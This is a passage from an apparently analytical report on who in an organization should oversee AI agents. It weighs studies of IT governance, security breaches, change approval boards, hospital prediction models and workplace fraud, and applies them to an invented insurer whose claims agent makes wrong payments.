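| Use and one other area | 6 | 6 |
| Infrastructure and projects (federal) | 5 | 4 |
| Infrastructure only (federal) | 1 | 0 |
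| None | 16 | 3 |

Full decentralization did badly, with only 3 of 16 states in the ranking. Federal states did about as well as centralized ones if the center also controlled projects. Denford and colleagues report that federal states without central control of projects performed poorly, but judging by the counts, there was only one such state.

If the pattern carried over to agents, divisions could decide how to use them as long as the center controlled the shared systems and the process of building and changing agents. At Tarn, the technology office would then have to approve the second copy of the claims agent before the motor division could run it, so the office would at least know the copy existed.

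There are reasons to discount the result. The ranking is based on a survey that governors and CIOs filled in. One of the survey's four subjects was architecture and infrastructure, where a strong central office can probably make a good impression more easily. Well-run states may also find it easier to centralize. Denford and colleagues urge caution in applying the findings to companies, because state governments have civil service rules, many conflicting goals, and managers who avoid risk because their failures are public.

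### Different goals favor different arrangements

Companies define good performance differently, and the results depend on the definition. Among the 117 listed companies for which Weill had financial data, leaders on profit tended to centralize, with senior business executives deciding principles, architecture and investment. Leaders on growth gave more control to the units, often including control over IT investment, and many reported several architectures where other companies had one. Leaders on the use of assets typically had duopolies for all five decisions. Weill presents these patterns as indicative, and three of the correlations fell slightly short of even the usual standard for exploratory research.

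These goals differ from catching misbehaving agents, and an agent that settles claims too generously may even help a division grow. A company that divides IT decisions the way the growth leaders do could therefore end up with more undetected faults.

The same difficulty affects newer research that favors the units. In *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* (2023), van der Meulen, also of MIT CISR, analyzed a 2022 survey of 342 organizational leaders. Van der Meulen recommends that leaders decide what the organization should achieve and why, and that teams decide how. Among organizations with at least $3 billion in revenue, those that gave operational decisions to half or more of their teams took about 244 days on average to spot an opportunity and act on it, compared with about 566 days for the more centralized ones. The decentralized organizations also reported profit margins 6.2 percentage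 points higher and revenue growth 9.8 points higher.

Only 61 organizations of that size took part, and successful companies may feel freer to trust their teams. More importantly for agents, acting quickly on an opportunity is different from noticing a fault quickly. A company that launches new products in less than half the time may also launch agents faster than anyone can check them. Van der Meulen partly allows for this. Teams may go ahead alone with experiments whose results are small, predictable or reversible, but might have to involve others when the stakes are high. The same test would let Tarn's home division change the wording of an agent's letters on its own, but not the agent's access to the bank account.

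Two other recent studies suggest that the benefits of local control depend on the technology and the business. *IT architecture flexibility and IT governance decentralisation* (2020), a survey of 322 international firms, found that decentralized governance strengthened the benefits of a flexible IT architecture, especially for firms whose markets varied a lot. *How Do Shared IT Applications Influence Agility?* (Queiroz, Tallon and Coltman, 2022) found that business units that shared applications to a moderate extent were less agile than those that shared very little or a great deal. The study covers shared software, not shared authority, but it gives reason to doubt that a halfway position automatically combines the advantages of both extremes.

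*How Does Information Technology Governance Impact Organizational Performance* (Palvia, Daneshvar Kakhki and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. It supports the view that IT governance improves performance by aligning IT with the business strategy and by helping the firm adapt, but it does not rank centralized against decentralized forms. The combined evidence therefore supports having deliberate governance of some kind more strongly than it supports any particular way of dividing IT decisions.

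### Knowledge on both sides

Tiwana and Kim (2015), in *Discriminating IT Governance*, avoided one of the main weaknesses of Weill's survey by questioning two people in each of 105 US firms, so that the person who described the governance didn't also grade its results. Zhang explains that a senior IT manager described the governance and what each department knew, while a manager from a business function rated how quickly the firm could use IT to pursue opportunities. According to Wu's *Week 8 Reading Summary*, Tiwana and Kim also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of a choice from the firm's reasons for making it. The method depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

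They started from Jensen and Meckling's principle that decision rights should go together with the relevant knowledge, which would give decisions about applications to the business functions and decisions about infrastructure to the IT department. When the business functions decide on applications, it helps if the IT department understands the business, because it can then support them better, and when the IT department decides on infrastructure, it helps if the business functions understand some of the technology. An arrangement improved agility only when it fitted what the departments knew outside their own specialty.

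*Knowledge-Governance Fit in Systems Development Projects* (Tiwana, 2008), an earlier study of 89 projects in 89 firms, points to a similar conclusion. It separated rights to manage a project's decisions from rights to control them, much as Fama and Jensen separated carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. How well a project went depended on how well these rights matched what the IT and client departments knew. One kind of right affected efficiency and the other effectiveness, so a project could run efficiently and still deliver the wrong system.

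For agents, this suggests that the side without the decision right needs training too. Tarn's technology office controls the policy database, but the claims managers should know enough about it to ask what a move would do to their agents. The home division may decide how its agent handles claims, but someone in the technology office should know why a cancellation date matters. The study measured agility rather than fault detection, so it can't show that such knowledge would have revealed the fault. Still, training is inexpensive to try and doesn't require taking authority away from anyone.

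Some companies combine the two kinds of knowledge in one person. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), based on interviews with 30 executives at nine companies, describes the telecommunications company One NZ, which had more than fifty AI agents early in 2026. Its business units define what each agent is for, a central group owns the data, architecture and delivery, and every agent has a named owner in the business. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance leader who worked inside the central AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. The researchers report that this arrangement made coordination easier, but they didn't test whether it led to fewer faults or faster correction.

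Research on decision rights for agents is still at an early stage. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise* describes an interview-based project and notes that there is limited evidence on how to allocate decisions between agents and people. MIT CISR (2026) still listed the project as current in August.

### Rules that managers can describe, and exceptions to them

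The best predictor of Weill's governance score was the share of senior managers who could accurately describe their company's IT governance. CIOs estimated this share at 38% on average. The share was about 50% in the better-scoring half of enterprises and below 30% in the poorer performers.

The same CIOs estimated this share and supplied the ratings behind the score, so an optimistic CIO would push both up. Simple, successful arrangements may also be easier to describe. The finding is still plausible for agents, because people can't use their authority to stop an agent if they don't know they have it. A company can check what its managers know without relying on anyone's opinion, by asking a dozen of them who may halt a particular agent and comparing their answers with who has the technical means to do it.

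Companies with clear rules also need a way to handle exceptions. Weill warned that without an official process, units will make unapproved exceptions anyway, and the rest of the company will learn little from them. For example, a division might quietly let an agent use an employee's login because the standard credentials don't open the system it needs.

The delivery company UPS had a process for exceptions to its IT architecture. The manager who wanted the exception wrote a one-page business case, and an IT architect wrote a one-page technical case. If they couldn't agree, the dispute went to the architecture committee, then to the CIO and finally to the executive committee. UPS granted the exception if the business case was sound, and kept a list of exceptions under review. If the new business grew large enough, UPS rebuilt the system to meet the standard.

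This is a joint decision, but if the two sides disagree, it moves up to someone who can settle it. It could suit requests where a week's delay does little harm, such as when a division wants to give an agent unusual access or raise its payment limit. The list may be the most useful part for oversight, since a central team could use it to see which agents differ from the standard and who argued for the difference. When Tarn moves its policy records to a new database, a standard test is most likely to miss those agents.

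## Do centrally governed organizations have fewer security breaches?

Most research on IT decisions has measured business results, but studies of security breaches measure harm more directly. Like a misbehaving agent, a breach is something somebody has to prevent, notice and stop, but breaches leave better records. US law requires hospitals to report theirs, and independent databases collect others from the news.

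Most of the evidence comes from healthcare and higher education. These sectors had the largest shares of data breaches from 2005 to 2015, at 26.9% and 16.8%, according to *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), an article from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business. In both sectors, organizations with more central control had fewer reported breaches. It is much less certain that central control was the reason, and a study of US federal agencies seems at first to contradict the pattern.

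### How far breaches resemble agent faults

Many breaches start with outsiders who choose their targets, while most harmful agent incidents in the Texas A&M collection involved no attacker. An organization could be good at keeping intruders out and still fail to notice that its own agent is paying the wrong people.

Some breach records do include ordinary failures, such as mishandled data, that are closer to an AI agent's mistakes than hacks are. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, analyzed the incidents that 24 federal agencies reported in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, an average of 1,964 per agency per year. By their figures, about 53% were cases of mishandled data, on computers or on paper, such as personal details emailed without encryption.

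A breach count also mixes prevention with detection. A low count can mean that few breaches happened, that nobody discovered them, or that the law didn't require a report. It also doesn't measure how long a breach lasted before anyone stopped it, which matters a lot once an agent is misbehaving. A fault like Tarn Mutual's, which caused a few dozen wrong payments a day, would probably never appear in a public database.

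### Universities with central IT

*Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on decision rights. The study covered 504 US colleges and universities over four years and found fewer breaches at those that centralized their IT decisions.

A university that suffers a breach may spend heavily on security later that year, so data from a single year could make it look as if the spending caused the breach. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues used a university's situation in an earlier year to predict breaches in a later one. The result held under other statistical models and after they removed 23 observations with unusually few students, little IT funding or few data centers.

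Centralization was more strongly associated with fewer breaches at universities with more varied IT, meaning many platforms, applications and vendors. According to Maryland Smith, the researchers' explanation is that a single department can rarely afford a security specialist, while a central office can share one among all departments. The central office can also alert every department when one finds a weakness. If the same holds for agents, a central team would be most useful to a company whose divisions buy agents from different vendors, but those divisions are also the most likely to resist it.

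The association was strongest at public universities and those that do more research. Research universities attract more attackers because they hold intellectual property as well as personal data. Defending against skilled attackers takes expertise that a central office can concentrate. It is less clear that this expertise would help with an error such as a misread insurance policy.

An earlier version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), reports that universities that outsourced their information security were also less likely to have a breach. A contractor doesn't normally decide which software the chemistry department buys, so some of the benefit of centralization may come from specialist skill rather than authority.

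Breaches are rare enough to make any such estimate uncertain. *Foundations of Information Security* (2014), from the higher-education IT association EDUCAUSE, counted 562 reported breaches at 324 institutions from 2005 to early 2014. Those institutions were about 7% of all US institutions, and the overall rate was roughly 1.3 breaches per 100 institutions per year. At that rate, the 1,278 yearly observations in Liu and colleagues' sample would contain only about 17 breaches. A sample with many large research universities would contain more, but probably still so few that a handful of cases could affect the result.

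Central IT also helped universities in a crisis unrelated to security. *How IT governance can make or break a university's crisis response* (Ryan, 2023) describes a study of 463 US universities that moved teaching online in 2020. Most instructors had one or two weeks to develop an online course, which normally takes about six. Universities with centralized IT did better at maintaining student satisfaction, which the researchers measured with ratings from a public website. The ratings came from students, so an IT office couldn't improve them by overlooking problems. One of the researchers thought centralization helped because every department had much the same problem at once. The same reasoning applies when several divisions run copies of a faulty agent, but not when the fault is in only one division's agent.

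### Hospital groups that leave decisions to their hospitals

Hospital groups differ widely in how much they let member hospitals decide, partly because many grew through mergers and never standardized their systems. Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2020), in *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems*, used 3,823 yearly observations of 446 US groups from 2009 to 2017. Groups had more breaches if their hospitals' services, software or connections with outsiders were more varied. Using the same security tools at every hospital prevented some of the breaches.

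The final version of the study, published in 2025, covers 445 hospital groups and adds an analysis of who makes their strategic decisions. *'Good Complexity' Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin's McCombs School of Business, reports more breaches in groups that left these decisions to member hospitals than in groups that made them centrally.

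The final version also distinguishes "complicated" from "complex". A group is complicated if its many connected parts interact in structured ways, and complex if they interact ad hoc. Ten hospitals that exchange records through one agreed form are complicated. If their staff also email each other spreadsheets whenever someone needs one, the group becomes complex. Complicatedness in services, IT and governance contributed most to breaches, and ad hoc interactions made its effect worse. (The summary lists local strategic decisions under complexity, but the paper treats them as part of complicatedness.)

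According to the summary, the most complex groups, with the widest variety of referrals between hospitals, were 29% more likely to have a breach than average. If the average group had a 10% chance of a breach in a year, theirs would be about 13%. The difference is modest and concerns how hospitals interact, so it doesn't measure the effect of decentralizing decisions.

"Strategic decisions" is also a broad category. A hospital that chooses its own services may choose its own software and security rules too, and any of these choices could explain the extra breaches. The finding is a reason to worry about autonomous units in general, but it doesn't show which decisions the center should take back.

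### Central authority or shared systems?

The largest effect in the hospital study comes from enterprise-wide data platforms, such as central data warehouses. These convert different hospitals' records into common formats, control how data flow between hospitals and standardize security settings. In the most complicated hospital groups, having one reduced breaches by up to 47%.

This result supports shared infrastructure more clearly than it supports central authority. A group can have a common data platform and still let each hospital decide which services to offer. Those local decisions are part of what makes a group complicated, so the result suggests that a common platform can offset some of the risk they add. Pang and Tanriverdi found something similar for cloud services, which standardize a federal agency's systems without taking over its decisions. For each additional percentage point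 of its IT budget that an agency spent on cloud services, it had about 1.5% fewer policy violations (cases in which staff mishandled data), although total incidents didn't measurably change.

Headquarters still needs at least the right to make hospitals connect to the platform and to set its security rules. If joining is optional, the hospitals with the oldest and most unusual systems have the most work to do and the best reasons to refuse, and they may well be the riskiest. A better test would compare hospital groups that have a platform but leave other decisions to their hospitals with groups that centralize decisions but have no platform. If the groups with a platform had fewer breaches, companies could get most of the protection while centralizing little.

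At Tarn, a platform could have prevented the fault. If both copies of the claims agent had read policy records through one shared interface, the technology office could have kept the cancellation date in the same place in that interface, even if the underlying database changed. The home and motor divisions could still have set their own payment limits.

Joining systems carries its own risk. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, compared hospitals around the closing of a merger with hospitals whose mergers were still at least two years away. In the two years around closing, the probability of a breach was about 6%, against 3% in the comparison group. Incompatible systems seem to explain only part of this difference. Hacking breaches rose by an estimated 1.98 percentage points in the year before closing, when hospitals couldn't yet have begun combining their systems,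 and by 1.62 points in the year after, when they began to do so. Clement attributes the earlier rise to hackers learning from merger news which hospitals are worth attacking.

Breaches caused by insiders are the better parallel for agents, but the evidence on them is weak. They rose by around 30% from a base of 2.7%, with so much variation that chance could explain the rise. Mergers also don't necessarily centralize decisions. Still, a company that moves agent oversight to a central team would be sensible to keep the old overseers until the new ones know the systems.

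### Federal agencies with dispersed staff

Pang and Tanriverdi's study of federal agencies appears to contradict the university and hospital results, because more dispersed agencies reported fewer incidents. They measured geographic dispersion as

1 − Σs²

where s is the share of an agency's employees who work in each state. The index is 0 if everyone works in one state and 0.9 if ten states have equal shares. They measured the diversity of an agency's functions in the same way, using shares of its budget. Their explanation is that criminals prefer agencies that keep valuable data in one place, since a single successful attack then yields more.

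Neither index measures who makes decisions. An agency with offices in fifty states can still run all their computers from Washington. Dispersed agencies also reported fewer cases of mishandled paper records, which hackers' choice of targets can't explain.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. The analysis compares each agency with itself over four years, and agencies rarely move many employees to other states in that time, so the result depends on very small changes in the index. Taken literally, a rise from 0.80 to 0.81 goes with 11% fewer incidents. A rise of 0.23, the typical difference between agencies, would go with 94% fewer, which is hard to believe.

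A third index in the study measures how evenly an agency divides its budget among its bureaus, and is probably the closest match to how a company is divided into business units. It had no clear relationship with total incidents in the main analysis. When Pang and Tanriverdi checked their results with a statistical model designed for counts, a more even division was associated with more incidents, and the result for diverse functions reversed. The finding on geographic dispersion did not hold in a separate database of personal data breaches. The abstract of Pang and Tanriverdi's later version, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (revised 2021), reports the benefits of modern systems and the cloud but doesn't mention dispersion.

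So the federal study is weak evidence against central authority. Its point about concentration is fair, though, because a central team that holds all of a company's agent credentials gives a thief one place to attack.

### When authority moved to the center

Comparisons between organizations would be more convincing if researchers could also observe what happens when an organization shifts authority. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, made such a shift. Its local facilities used to make their own IT spending decisions. In October 2005, the VA began reorganizing its IT to gain more authority over its resources, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Melvin and Wilshusen, 2007), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

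The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) first chose what it called a "federated model". According to Nextgov's *VA's IT centralization could slow security fixes* (2006), the CIO would run IT operations, while the VA's large divisions kept control of developing new systems. Lawmakers and auditors worried about security, which has to cover a system from planning to maintenance. Officials said that dividing this work between parts of the department left too much room for error.

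In May 2006, a burglar stole a laptop and a storage device from the home of a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) analyst. The devices reportedly held personal information on more than 26 million people. The head of the department testified that he learned of the theft almost two weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veteran Affairs*. After the theft, the VA finalized a decision to put IT management, development and budgets under its chief information officer, according to Nextgov's *VA centralization takes hold* (2008).

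At the VA, a breach contributed to centralization, which makes the effect of centralization hard to judge. If the VA had fewer breaches afterwards, the new structure might be the reason, but almost any year would compare well with one that included a theft on that scale. The theft also prompted other security measures at the same time. Formal authority also changed before daily practice did. GAO found that during the reorganization the VA was still managing information security with its existing processes, many of which had the weaknesses it hoped to remove.

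A law that applies to many agencies at once should be a better experiment, because it applies regardless of which agencies have just had a breach. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, passed in December 2014, gave agency CIOs significantly more power over IT spending, then more than $80 billion a year. Nextgov's *Why It Still Sucks to Be a CIO in Government* (2015) cites the Interior Department, with 70,000 employees in nearly a dozen bureaus and offices, as an example of the problem the law addressed.

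No published study appears to estimate the law's effect on breaches, and a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. In 2016 the government stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that had no impact on their operations. Reported incidents fell 60%, from 77,183 in fiscal 2015 to 30,899 in fiscal 2016, mostly because of this change. Pang and Tanriverdi note that the figures for the two years aren't comparable.

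Agencies also carried out the law unevenly. In 2016, GAO found that 13 of 24 agencies had not fully defined the role of their chief information security officer. According to FCW's *Agencies backsliding on FITARA* (2017), a GAO director said in April 2017 that agencies had taken steps backwards on giving CIOs authority. A useful study would have to measure how much authority each CIO gained and count only the types of incidents that agencies had to report throughout the study period. Federal officials told GAO that centralized policies and procedures were essential to their security programs, but this is their opinion, and they may have helped write those policies.

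### Other explanations for the difference

Organizations choose how to govern themselves, so a well-run university may both centralize its IT and fix its software promptly. Its good management, rather than centralization, could then explain why it has fewer breaches. Using earlier data to predict later breaches doesn't rule this out, because good management lasts for years. Liu and colleagues corrected for self-selection when they estimated the effect of outsourcing security, but they mention no such correction for centralization.

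Security spending could also affect the comparison if centralized organizations spend more, but its effect is hard to isolate. In Pang and Tanriverdi's main analysis of the federal data, agencies reported more incidents as they spent more on security, but in their check using the count model, they reported fewer. Spending may prevent incidents, reveal incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed, or increase in response to past incidents.

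Executives' IT expertise may also affect how often companies are breached. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers 2005 to 2017, found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, found that chief executives' IT experience and boards' ties to technology firms reduced the risk at larger Fortune 500 companies compared with smaller ones. Neither study measured who made IT decisions. A chief executive who understands IT might centralize it, hire better people or ask harder questions, and only the first would support central ownership.

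The hardest explanation to rule out is that central and local teams discover different shares of the breaches that occur. The table uses invented figures for 100 organizations of each type.

| | Actual breaches | Share discovered | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If central teams discover more** | | | |
| Centralized | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Decentralized | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| **If central teams discover less** | | | |
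| Centralized | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Decentralized | 10 | 80% | 8 |

If central teams discover more breaches than local teams do, the true benefit at the universities would be larger than the published one, which counts only known breaches. If they discover fewer, centralized organizations look safer only because they miss more. Central teams seem more likely to discover more hacking, since specialists who can see the whole network should notice intruders that a department would miss. With agents, there is a serious possibility that central teams discover less, because many agent faults look normal to anyone who doesn't know the local work.

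Measurements from outside the organization avoid this problem. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017), in *The Effects of Security Management on Security Events*, used a monitoring company's sensors to observe traffic to and from 480 of the Fortune 500 companies over 294 days. The sensors recorded more than 33 million security events, such as contact between servers that control hijacked machines and a company's computers. Companies were more likely to have security events on days when they left a larger number of vulnerable network entry points open. Nagle and colleagues didn't examine who made security decisions, but researchers could combine data like theirs with a survey of decision rights.

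For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a record that neither the central team nor the business units control. Tarn's bank has a list of every payment the claims agents made. An auditor could match that list against cancelled policies and count the invalid payments that each division and the technology office failed to report.

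## What do people close to the work catch that central reviewers miss?

Breach records can't show whether people who do the work every day notice agent faults that a central team misses. The closest evidence comes from software releases, hospital prediction models and workplace fraud, where researchers have some data on who catches which problems.

### Approval before a change goes live

Many companies require someone outside a software team to approve its changes before they go live. The approver is often a change advisory board, a committee that reviews requests from the whole organization, perhaps once a week. A new agent, a wider permission or a new set of instructions is also a change to a live system, so a company could easily have the same board review them.

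The best-known research on these boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a program that surveys software professionals and joined Google Cloud in 2018. "DevOps" means that the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, compares four ways of handling approval. It uses DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Yates's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, gives the results.

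| Who approves changes | Link with software delivery performance |
|---|---|
| An outside manager or board, for all changes | Lower |
| An outside manager or board, for high-risk changes only | No significant link |
| A colleague on the team (peer review) | Higher |
| Nobody | Higher |

A book quoted in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) reports that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure someone has to fix. The book calls it "worse than having no change approval process at all".

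The last row of the table weakens this evidence for local reviewers. Teams with no approval process also did well, so the advantage of peer review may come from not having to wait rather than from colleagues noticing more.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes. Low performers typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and took between a week and a month to restore service after a failure. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report, read literally, says that it did, but the rest of the passage contradicts it.) The data also supported a possible explanation for harm, which is that approvals slow a team down, so it saves up its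 changes and releases them in larger, riskier batches.

Distance from the work may also matter. DORA's current guidance warns that people far removed from a change might not understand what it will affect. Yates describes meetings where each request concerns only one or two of the members, and the board asks the same questions every time, such as whether the change can be reversed. At Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer, a board like this would probably approve the move to a new policy database, because the technology office would have a plan for reversing it and nobody would think to ask where the claims agent looks for a cancellation date.

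For agents, slow recovery is a bigger worry than slow releases. Tarn's two faulty copies together lose $48,000 a day. If the company leaves them running until a weekly board approves the repair, the average wait of three and a half days costs $168,000.

### How far to trust the surveys

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. DORA had no list of software professionals to draw from, so it advertised through email lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to people familiar with DevOps, many of whom may have already believed that approval boards are bad practice. Each respondent both described the approval process and rated the team's performance, a weakness that Tiwana and Kim avoided in their study of IT decisions. The link between approvals and performance met a looser statistical standard than most other links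 in the report.

A survey like this can also miss a real benefit. Suppose 20% of changes fail at one company and 10% at another. The first company then sets up a board, which halves its failure rate. Both companies now have a rate of 10%, so a survey would show no benefit from the board. This could easily happen, because companies sometimes introduce boards after a series of failed releases, as Yates notes.

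Company size also complicates the comparison. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy processes and partly to tightly connected systems. Large companies tend to have both, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the board.

*A review of Accelerate*, by a practicing software engineer, calls the book's claim to scientific validation questionable but its main recommendations mostly fine. The same could be said of the findings on approval. A weekly meeting almost certainly adds delay, but it is much less certain that the meeting prevents no failures.

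DORA's category of "outside" reviewers includes senior managers, who may work in the team's own division rather than in a central group. Tarn's home division could therefore create the same problem for itself by making the head of claims approve every small change to the agent.

### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had better data. For a review published in February 2021, it used questionnaires, workshops and data on about a million technology changes that a sample of financial firms had made in 2019. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that only 1.6% of the changes led to an incident, but that still meant 13,767 incidents. About 14% of these affected customers, or around 80 per firm. The incident rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes.

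The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA said this raised questions about how well boards work as a safeguard. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risks, but Osborne Clarke suspects they overestimated it.

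According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA also suggested a kinder interpretation, that the boards may work more like "flight control" than quality control. A board that keeps changes from interfering with each other could be useful even if it never rejects one. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change*, report that dependence on other projects was the most consistent threat to a successful change.

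### What a 90% approval rate can mean

An approval rate alone can't show whether a board is a weak filter. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and about 34 (3.8%) of the 900 approved changes cause incidents. If the rejected changes were no riskier than the rest, about 4 of them would have caused incidents, so the board stopped about 4 of 38 bad changes, or 10%. But if all 100 would have caused incidents, the board stopped 100 of about 134, or 75%.

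A board can also have much of its effect before it votes, because teams that expect hard questions may test more carefully or drop a weak request before anyone sees it. A board that rejects nothing might therefore still prevent many incidents. But its record would be the same if its members were too busy to read the requests, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

A company can find out which is closer to the truth at its own board by submitting a few requests with deliberate faults and counting how many the board catches. It could also compare the first draft of each request with the approved version. If the drafts at Tarn never change and the board approves an agent with no spending limit, the board isn't checking much.

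The FCA's data offer some support for formal governance. Firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Governance may work better once people have practiced it. But firms also tend to replace their arrangements after something goes badly wrong, so new arrangements may be more common at firms with troubled systems. The finding also doesn't distinguish central from local governance.

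Other features of the successful firms make it even harder to isolate the effect of governance. They released changes more often and in smaller batches, and Moyle and colleagues note that firms with frequent releases also tended to use the cloud more and have fewer old systems. Pinsent Masons also reports fewer incidents at firms that could draw on a wide range of technical and business knowledge, which suggests that who sits on a board matters, as well as whether a company has one.

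Emergency changes are an exception, because they often skip the usual checks but led to incidents less than half as often as major changes. Emergency fixes may well be smaller and simpler, so this doesn't show that checks are useless. The FCA suggested the rate could be lower because people are more aware of risk in an emergency, or because an incident is already open. Either way, the team is probably paying close attention when the change goes live. A company could arrange similar attention for agents by having claims staff check every payment on the first day after a change.

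### The same model in different hospitals

Some faults appear only when a system is used under local conditions, even after careful review. Hospitals have learned this from prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk but don't act by themselves. A software company typically sells one model to many hospitals, much as a central team might give one agent to many divisions.

The best-known case involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, developed the model and reported that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of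 Michigan and found a figure of 63%.

At the alert threshold the Michigan researchers examined, Epic's model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from differences in how each defined and timed sepsis. Timing matters because an alert is of little use if doctors have already started treatment. These figures are for an earlier version of the model, which Epic has since revised, but they show how far a supplier's average can be from one hospital's experience.

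A model's performance can also vary between hospitals under the same management. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one US network. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses, which is where hospitals needed it more. A single figure for the whole network would have hidden this.

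Researchers with statistical training and access to thousands of records discovered Michigan's problem. A nurse might notice that many alerts are false, but is unlikely to work out that the model misses two-thirds of cases, because a missed case produces no alert. So the hospital evidence supports testing on local data more than relying on the impressions of local staff.

Many hospitals don't test predictive models on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had checked for bias. A brief from the federal health IT office put the share that evaluated accuracy at about four in five for 2024. In the 2023 survey, hospitals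 were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, developed their own models or belonged to a larger health system. The link with health system membership suggests that a central organization can help its members test locally, perhaps because they can share its specialists.

Small units can also have too few cases to tell how well a model works. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and Michigan's sepsis rate of about 7% would have 140 cases. If the model found a third of them, the hospital could be fairly confident that the share it finds in the long run is between 25% and 41%. But if a condition affected only 6 patients a year and the model found 2, that share could plausibly be from 4% to 78%. Serious agent faults may be at least as rare, so a single division often won't have enough of them to judge an agent. It makes sense for divisions to label their own cases and a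 central team to combine the results, as long as the team also looks at each division separately.

Before starting its copy of the claims agent, Tarn's motor division could have tested it on a few hundred old motor claims and compared its decisions with those of experienced staff. The agent could get good results on home claims and still misunderstand a motor policy.

### How workplace fraud comes to light

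Employee fraud resembles AI agent misbehavior in that the harm comes from someone or something with legitimate access, and the records may look normal. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

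Employees supplied 55% of the tips and so uncovered roughly 24% of all frauds, considerably more than the auditors did. Customers, vendors and other outsiders had no duty to look for fraud, but they supplied 34% of the tips and so uncovered about 15% of all frauds, the same share as the auditors.

Employees greatly outnumber auditors, though. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 5 internal auditors, and 100 frauds come to light in these proportions. The employees find 24 and the auditors 15, which is one fraud for every 42 employees and three for every auditor. The company still needs its auditors, but if it listens only to them, it will miss many frauds that someone else has noticed.

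ACFE's cases also leave out undiscovered frauds, so they can't show the share of all frauds that employees notice. They don't show how often a central control prevented a fraud, either.

Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those that internal auditors found. Automated monitoring of transactions or data found far fewer frauds, but it found them after a median of 7 months. It may mainly catch frauds that leave obvious traces in the data, so it wouldn't necessarily have caught the others sooner. Still, an agent that makes mistakes every day could do a lot of damage in a year, about $17.5 million at Tarn's rate of loss.

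Agents will probably also prompt fewer tips than people do. In 84% of the fraud cases, the fraudster showed at least one behavioral warning sign that coworkers could have noticed. An agent that misreads a database field shows no such sign. Customers will report only some faults. If Tarn's agent refused valid claims, customers would complain, but a customer who gets $600 on a cancelled policy has little reason to. Tips would therefore reveal harm to customers sooner than harm to the company, which needs other checks for overpayments.

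A tip requires someone local to notice a problem and a channel for reporting it, and that channel is often run centrally. Organizations with a hotline or other formal reporting mechanism had a median loss of $100,000 and caught frauds after a median of 11 months. Without one, the figures were $150,000 and 17 months. Organizations with hotlines may be better run in other ways, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. But a hotline is cheap, and it addresses Hayek's concern that local knowledge gets lost on the way to headquarters. Tarn could put a button next to each payment that lets a claims handler report a doubtful one to the head of claims and the technology office.

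### Why people close to the work also miss faults

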